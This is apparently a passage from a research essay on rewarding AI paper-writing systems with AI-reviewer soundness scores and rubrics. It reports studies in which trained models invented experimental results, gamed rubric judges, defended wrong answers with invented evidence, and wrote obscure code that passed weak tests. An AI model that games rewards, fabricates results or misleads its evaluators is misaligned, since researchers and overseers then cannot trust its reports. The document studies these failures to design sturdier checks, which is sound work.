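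Nguyen and Bagci also planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had AI agents revise them. Agents without a checking tool left about three errors per paper, and a new AI review gave the revised papers an average of 27.0 out of 100. When a program checked each number and reported mistakes to the agent, no planted errors remained, but the average score was still 27.0.

But a score that is insensitive to errors does not necessarily encourage them. In another of their experiments, agents revised papers over four rounds to raise an AI reviewer's score, and the error rate per number did not consistently increase. The agents mostly computed new results correctly from the data they had. A score that ignores errors gives a system little reason to add them unless they make the results more impressive, but it gives no protection if the system starts making errors for another reason.

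All of these drops are in overall scores. A soundness score might fall further, because the reviewer would have only soundness to weigh. This would be easy to test, since many AI reviewers already give both scores. Until somebody tests it, evidence that an AI reviewer can find a flaw should not count as evidence that its soundness score will reflect the flaw.

A developer could try to close the gap by calculating the score from the stated flaws, for example by deducting a fixed number of points for each one according to its severity, so that the penalty no longer depends on the reviewer's general impression. But if only 57.6% of a reviewer's criticisms were valid, more than two in five deductions would be for problems that aren't real or don't matter, and a system could avoid them by writing papers that give the reviewer less to comment on. Asking the reviewer to compare two drafts side by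 side might also help, as it did in the pilot. However, the pilot's drafts were identical except for the errors, while two drafts in training would differ in many other ways, including how confident they sounded.

### Whether scores separate strong papers from weak ones

Planted flaws are artificial, so it is worth checking whether AI scores follow the quality of ordinary papers. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write full reviews of a sample of ICLR 2025 submissions. They used one human reviewer's rating of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, and compared GPT-4o's scores with those of the paper's other reviewers.

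GPT-4o gave almost every paper an overall rating of 6 or 7. Its soundness scores were higher than the human ones at every level of quality and barely rose as quality increased. The same was true of its presentation and contribution scores. One human rating is a noisy measure of quality, which would flatten any reviewer's scores somewhat, but the other human reviewers' scores still rose more clearly. If a developer trained a system on soundness scores like GPT-4o's, better research would receive almost no extra reward. Most of the variation in reward would come from noise and from whatever else the reviewer responded to, such as wording.

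People who used a language model to help write their reviews gave more informative scores. They rated weak papers more generously than other reviewers did, but still distinguished them from strong ones. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers overruled the model's scores or only used it to write up their own opinions.

Newer models are better at telling strong papers from weak ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared highly regarded papers from ICLR and NeurIPS with poorly regarded ones, judging by citations, awards and review scores. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. But the papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have recognized some of the famous ones. They also came from opposite ends of the range, which makes them easier to tell apart than two drafts by the same system.

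Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found that GPT-5.5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53, again on a sample without borderline papers. They then compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 AI-written papers on matching topics. The system that wrote the AI papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, and the researchers capped its reported improvements at the size of those in the matching human papers.

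| AI reviewer | Average rating, human-written | Average rating, AI-written | Human-written paper higher | AI-written paper higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

All three reviewers favored the papers whose results came from prediction. To see whether people agreed, Li, Gu and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had favored the AI-written paper most strongly. Two annotators with graduate training in computer science judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties.

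There are too few judgments to show that people prefer the human papers in general, and a split of 17 to 10 could easily happen by chance. The comparison also used the pairs with the largest gaps, where the AI reviewer is most likely to have made a mistake, so disagreement there is unsurprising. Still, the comparison suggests that the AI reviewer's strongest preferences for AI-written papers were not a reliable sign of better work.

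Li, Gu and colleagues also found that the AI reviewers rated papers exposing limitations or risks of AI models 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human rating. If soundness scores have the same bias, a soundness reward would discourage a system from investigating where its own method fails, even though such investigation often makes the evidence for a method convincing.

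A complaint can also disappear from AI reviews without anyone fixing the problem. In the same project, a model revised papers using the AI reviewer's comments. Annotators then checked 174 complaints that appeared in the first reviews but not in the reviews of the revised papers, excluding any that would have needed new experiments or figures. The revisions had addressed only 81 of the 174 (47%). Some of the others probably disappeared because AI reviews vary from one reading to the next, but a developer who counted every missing complaint as an improvement would still have been wrong about more than half of them.

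### Flaws that a paper does not reveal

The experiments in *LLM-REVal*'s AI-written papers never took place, but no reviewer could have been sure of that from the text. The invented results in *CycleResearcher*'s papers pose the same problem, and neither better reading nor a stricter soundness prompt would solve it.

AI reviewers might notice worse science more often if they could read more than the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues of whether an auditor could recognize hidden methodological failures in the work of automated research systems. With only the manuscript, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would be right about half the time. When the auditor also had records of how the system had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

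Nguyen and Bagci's checking program also recalculates the numbers. For each number it adds, the writing agent has to write a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data, and the program reruns that code and compares the answers. Nguyen and Bagci tested the program on numbers that AI agents had written during ordinary revisions, without planted errors. Human checkers found 16 mistakes in the part of the sample they recalculated. The program caught 14 of them and an audit by Opus caught 12. Together, the program and the audit caught all 16 but also flagged 31 correct numbers.

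A check like this is close to the replication score in the fixed-budget model, but it covers less than soundness does. The program missed two mistakes because the agent's code computed something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, the code counted 14 data series when only 12 were distinct. The program also can't check whether the experiment was a fair test of the claim, or whether the agent left out another experiment that went badly.

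## What happens when a model is trained on separate scores

The evidence so far comes from reviewers scoring papers that were not written by models trained on those reviewers' scores. The comparison outlined earlier would test the effect of such training directly. Researchers would train two copies of one paper-writing model, one on the overall rating and the other with a separate reward for soundness, and auditors would check the research in both sets of papers.

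Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an AI paper writer on separate scores. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems for peer review. Only one system in its summary table, *CycleResearcher* (Weng and colleagues), uses reviews to train a paper writer, and it rewarded only the overall rating. The closest evidence comes from that system, from a model trained to write research plans, and from chatbots trained on one or more criteria.

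### A paper writer trained on the overall rating

Weng and colleagues trained an AI reviewer on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It simulates a panel of reviewers in order from the harshest to the most generous. They then trained the paper-writing model using the panel's ratings of its drafts for 4,152 reference lists, and repeated the process with new drafts from the updated model.

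This training raised the average rating only slightly, from 5.12 to 5.36. But when Weng and colleagues kept the best of 100 drafts, the average rose to 7.02, above the 5.69 that the same AI reviewer gave to accepted conference papers.

Three experts in language processing then reviewed drafts selected this way. For comparison, they reviewed papers by AI Scientist, an earlier automated system that runs its own experiments. They saw only the anonymized text and followed ICLR's guidelines.

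| Average score from the experts | Overall (1–10) | Soundness (1–4) | Presentation (1–4) | Contribution (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AI Scientist | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The AI reviewer scored the selected drafts above accepted papers, but the experts' average of 4.8 was far below the 6.4 that human reviewers had given to accepted ICLR 2024 papers. Some of this gap is due to chance, because picking the highest-scoring of 100 drafts favors those the AI reviewer happened to overrate. Some may also come from features that the AI reviewer rates more highly than people do. The published scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

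The experts scored CycleResearcher above AI Scientist by 0.4 points on soundness and 0.2 on presentation. Because they compared two different systems, not one system before and after training, the larger lead on soundness is only weak evidence that rewarding the overall rating did more than add polish. CycleResearcher had also invented all its results. Under Dycke and Gurevych's definition, none of its empirical findings are sound, yet the experts scored its papers as sounder than those of a system that ran its experiments.

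The AI reviewer had the same blind spot. It gave CycleResearcher's unselected drafts an average soundness score of 2.71 and gave 955 preprints by human researchers 2.70. If Weng and colleagues had rewarded soundness instead of the overall rating, training would still not have favored real results over invented ones. They warn that the model might exploit the reviewer by learning superficial patterns, partly because the reviewer stays fixed while the model changes. They plan to update the two together.

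Repeating their procedure with soundness as the reward would be a simple first version of the missing experiment. Auditors could check whether the conclusions followed from the reported results, but they would have no experiments to rerun, so a full test needs a system that does real research.

### What it takes to separate two scores

Earlier work had already split a reward in two and discarded the unwanted part. Chatbots often learn to write longer answers because the people who compare answers tend to prefer long ones. To counter this, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model that gives each answer a quality score and a length score, and learns to predict people's choices from the sum. Extra terms in the training objective push the length score to follow the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and push the correlation between the quality score and length toward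 zero. The developer then trains the chatbot on the quality score alone.

One measure of rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a small study, eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from chatbots trained this way to those from chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model. But some bias toward longer answers remained. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, the new reward model's choice matched theirs only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%.

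A soundness reward that ignores presentation resembles the method in *ODIN*, but the separation is much weaker. *ODIN* enforces the separation between its two scores during training, whereas reviewers are only told to score soundness and presentation separately. In the rewriting experiments, confident framing still raised soundness scores despite that instruction.

*ODIN* also depends on a program that can count length. A developer could use the method on other countable features, such as the hedges and boosters that Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied. Using it on ablations would be riskier because careful papers probably contain more of them. A soundness score with no correlation to their number might no longer rise when a paper includes the ablations its claims need.

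### Training on approval

*ODIN* dealt with overlong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, also 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to recognize. It used programming problems and questions about long passages, because the answers to both can be checked. For the passage questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and another on general chatbot preferences. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes per question or ten minutes per program.

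| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong human judgments, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

The answers barely became more correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. On the passage questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. In a research paper, those habits would make the work look more rigorous while making it less sound.

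Peer reviewers have more than the three minutes these evaluators had, and the experiment's 7-billion-parameter models were much weaker than current ones. A longer review would catch some of the errors, but a stronger model could also argue better for a wrong result. The experiment had no separate criteria, so it can't show whether asking about soundness alone would have helped. The evaluators were already judging only correctness, though, and were paid more for correct judgments.

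### Rewarding many criteria at once

Much research since 2024 has replaced the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. A rubric extends the idea behind a separate soundness score, since it can have a dozen or more criteria instead of three.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge was the cheap and fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models that played no part in the training applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met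 were rejected by all three outside judges.

With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions:

- In 36% of the cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
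- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left out or only implied.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something that was merely related to what the criterion required.

A judge could make all three mistakes with a soundness criterion such as "the paper includes an ablation that supports its main claim". It could credit any ablation, infer the supporting result from a confident discussion, or accept an ablation of a different component. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another mistake, "Vacuous Credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances although the required content is missing. In a paper, the equivalent might be a claim that the experiments carefully control for confounding factors when the methods include no such controls.

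A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

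The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that reward correct content or avoiding something undesirable. The trained model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these patterns are correlations, and they trained each version only once. The outside judges are also language models with biases, although such judges usually favor longer answers, which would have helped the trained model.

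A soundness rubric for research papers would directly reward the appearance of rigor if it consisted mostly of things to include, such as ablations, error bars and a limitations section. Those are easy to list, but soundness depends more on avoiding faults, such as claims that go beyond the results, and nobody can list every form those faults might take.

Several teams have proposed repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and fix defects in a rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell, without consulting outside judges, when to stop training. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the developer measures how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this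 measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores, whereas the weak judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use the measure to tell when a model that writes papers has stopped improving, but not whether its papers are sound.

### Research plans that became sounder and more complicated

The closest study to the missing experiment is about research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to write plans, with an unchanged copy as the judge. A criterion counted as met only if the judge found that the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient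 in cost and effort. Plans over 750 words lost reward because early versions had grown much longer during training.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the plans the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgment.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
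| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence that training on separate criteria can improve something like soundness. The judges were human experts with plenty of time, and the word limit kept plans from winning on length alone. But the soundness question asked which plan proposed a more thorough investigation, for example by checking for confounders and competing hypotheses, so experts could have rewarded checks that looked thorough but added little. Their answers on feasibility suggest that this happened to some extent, since nearly two-thirds of them thought the trained model's plan had more unnecessary complexity or was otherwise less feasible.

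The results look most like the mixed outcome, in which real soundness and its appearance both increase, but this is unconfirmed because nobody carried out the plans. The trained model was also compared with the untrained one, so the results don't show whether training on a single overall score would have worked as well.

Later in training, the scores from the model's own judge kept rising, but after about 120 steps, the scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that took no part in the training, no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the judge's scores. They therefore used the version from step 100, whereas a developer who relied on the training scores would have continued and released a worse model.

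The judge already assessed efficiency separately, as one of the seven guidelines. It found that the plans became more efficient, while Claude found that they became less efficient. Assessing efficiency separately did not protect it, because the judge couldn't assess it well.

### Soundness as a pass-or-fail condition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies one cause of gaming as rewards that add criteria together, because a model can miss a critical criterion and recover the reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the results support the main claim. A paper that fails only this criterion earns 0.9. A sound paper without an extra ablation table or a longer limitations section might earn 0.8, so training would favor the unsound paper.

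The alternative in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to group criteria that must all hold. A developer could go further by giving unsound papers no reward and using the other scores to rank the rest. This fits Dycke and Gurevych's definition better than adding the scores does, because one broken link makes a finding unsound. Goel and colleagues' judge worked in a similar way within each criterion. When they trained a smaller model without the general guidelines, counting a criterion as met whenever the plan addressed it, Claude judged that the model's plans met 19.8% of the criteria, compared with 29.7% when the guidelines were used in training. However, Claude applied the guidelines in both evaluations, which favored the model trained on them.

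A pass-or-fail condition makes it hard to hide a serious flaw behind many small strengths. It also gives a system less reason to pile on ablations, since looking more rigorous doesn't help a paper that has already passed. The system still has an incentive to get past the reviewer with as little effort as possible, and the easiest way may still be to use confident wording or leave out an awkward result. As in the effort model, the outcome depends on whether passing takes less effort with real rigor or without it.

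The reviewer's detection rate is therefore critical. *ProReviewer* found 27% of the planted flaws in its test. If that reviewer enforced the condition and caught each flaw independently, a paper with one flaw would pass 73% of the time and a paper with three would pass 39% of the time. GPT-5.5, running inside OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of a different set of errors. At that rate, the same papers would pass 28% and 2% of the time. Real detection isn't independent, because reviewers miss some kinds of flaws nearly every time, and training would push the system toward those flaws.

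False alarms and strict passing conditions can also slow training. Many training algorithms compare several drafts written for the same task and learn from the differences in reward. If only one draft in 20 passes, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no passing draft (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the algorithm learns nothing from those groups. A developer might have to start with a lenient condition and tighten it as the papers improve.

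*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of condition to train a model that writes reviews. A review that broke a hard constraint earned zero, and the others earned a weighted score. Such a rule can enforce only what its judge can check. In a human evaluation, the trained model gave more useful advice on how to revise a paper, but its technical accuracy still lagged.

### Rerunning code and checking proofs

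A program can do some of the checking instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses deterministic checks where it can and shows the judge model only the material it needs for each criterion. For a paper, a program like Nguyen and Bagci's could check the reported numbers. A judge deciding whether a table supports a claim would see only the table and the claim, so a confident abstract could not bias its decision.

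Rerunning the code would force a system like CycleResearcher to run the experiments in an ablation table instead of inventing the results. Rerunning is the closest practical equivalent to the replication score in the effort model.

But a system can also game a reward that comes from running code. In the programming part of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from running the model's programs on the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the tests evaluators wrote but were still partly wrong. The two-test reward had seemed a good stand-in for human judgment because it correlated with evaluators' ratings at 0.59, almost as well as those ratings correlated with each other (0.63), but the two tests and the evaluators missed the same errors.

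In research, the equivalent is an experiment that reproduces perfectly and shows very little. Suppose a paper claims that a new memory component helps a model answer questions about long documents, but the ablation removes an unrelated component and accuracy barely changes. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same numbers, which don't show whether the memory component helps. In Dycke and Gurevych's terms, the result is sound but isn't part of R(c), the results that support the conclusion. A comparison with a badly tuned competing method would reproduce just as well, and so would a lucky run if the code fixes the random seed.

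Auditors can make some of these tricks harder by rerunning the experiments with new random seeds, or by waiting until the system has finished the paper to choose which component to remove. With the second check, the system can't prepare only the ablations that look good. These checks cost much more than having a model read the text, especially with thousands of drafts. Goel and colleagues used rubrics partly because carrying out research plans is slow and expensive, and in medicine often impossible.

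Similarly, if a reward requires a proof that a computer can verify, a system can't impress reviewers with formal notation that hides a mistake. But the computer checks only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. In the case of Adam, which Lipton and Steinhardt criticized, a proof checker would have exposed the mistake in the proof, but not the fact that the theorem didn't apply to most uses of the algorithm. A system rewarded for checked proofs could add correct theorems that support none of the paper's claims.

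### Rewarding later citations

A developer could reward papers that other researchers go on to use, rather than checking the work directly. Real citations are hard for a system to produce by itself, and a method that fails for everyone who tries it may not collect many. But citations take years to arrive, so developers train a model to predict them.

*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI reviewer in this way. The target rating for each paper is its number of citations divided by five, capped at 10, and the reviewer's reward falls as its rating moves away from the target. The reviewer also gets a bonus for giving a high rating to a paper with more than 150 citations. Its ratings correlated with citations at 0.65, compared with 0.39 for human reviewers' ratings, across 218 papers that conferences had rejected, that later appeared elsewhere, and that became public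 only after the underlying model's training cutoff.

That is an impressive improvement in predicting citations, but Rasool and colleagues call citations a "noisy attention proxy" and say they don't treat them as a measure of rigor. Popular topics attract citations, and researchers also cite papers to criticize them. The system is even less suitable as a soundness reward because it reads only the title, the abstract and as much of the opening text as fits into 2,048 tokens along with its instructions. A flaw in the experiments would usually appear later in the paper.

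*ReviewGuard* trains a reviewer. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to propose research ideas. They first trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The best version was right 82.7% of the time. The idea-proposing model then suggested several follow-up ideas for a given paper, each with a title and abstract, and the judge compared every pair of ideas. An idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Other language models judged that the trained model's ideas had more potential impact than the ideas it proposed before training.

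This may be a reasonable way to look for promising questions, since an idea has no results that could be unsound. If it were used to reward finished papers, it would not penalize decorative ablations or invented results, because the judge reads only titles and abstracts. The system could raise its predicted citations by writing a more exciting abstract, and the real citations that might prove the prediction wrong would come years after training ended.
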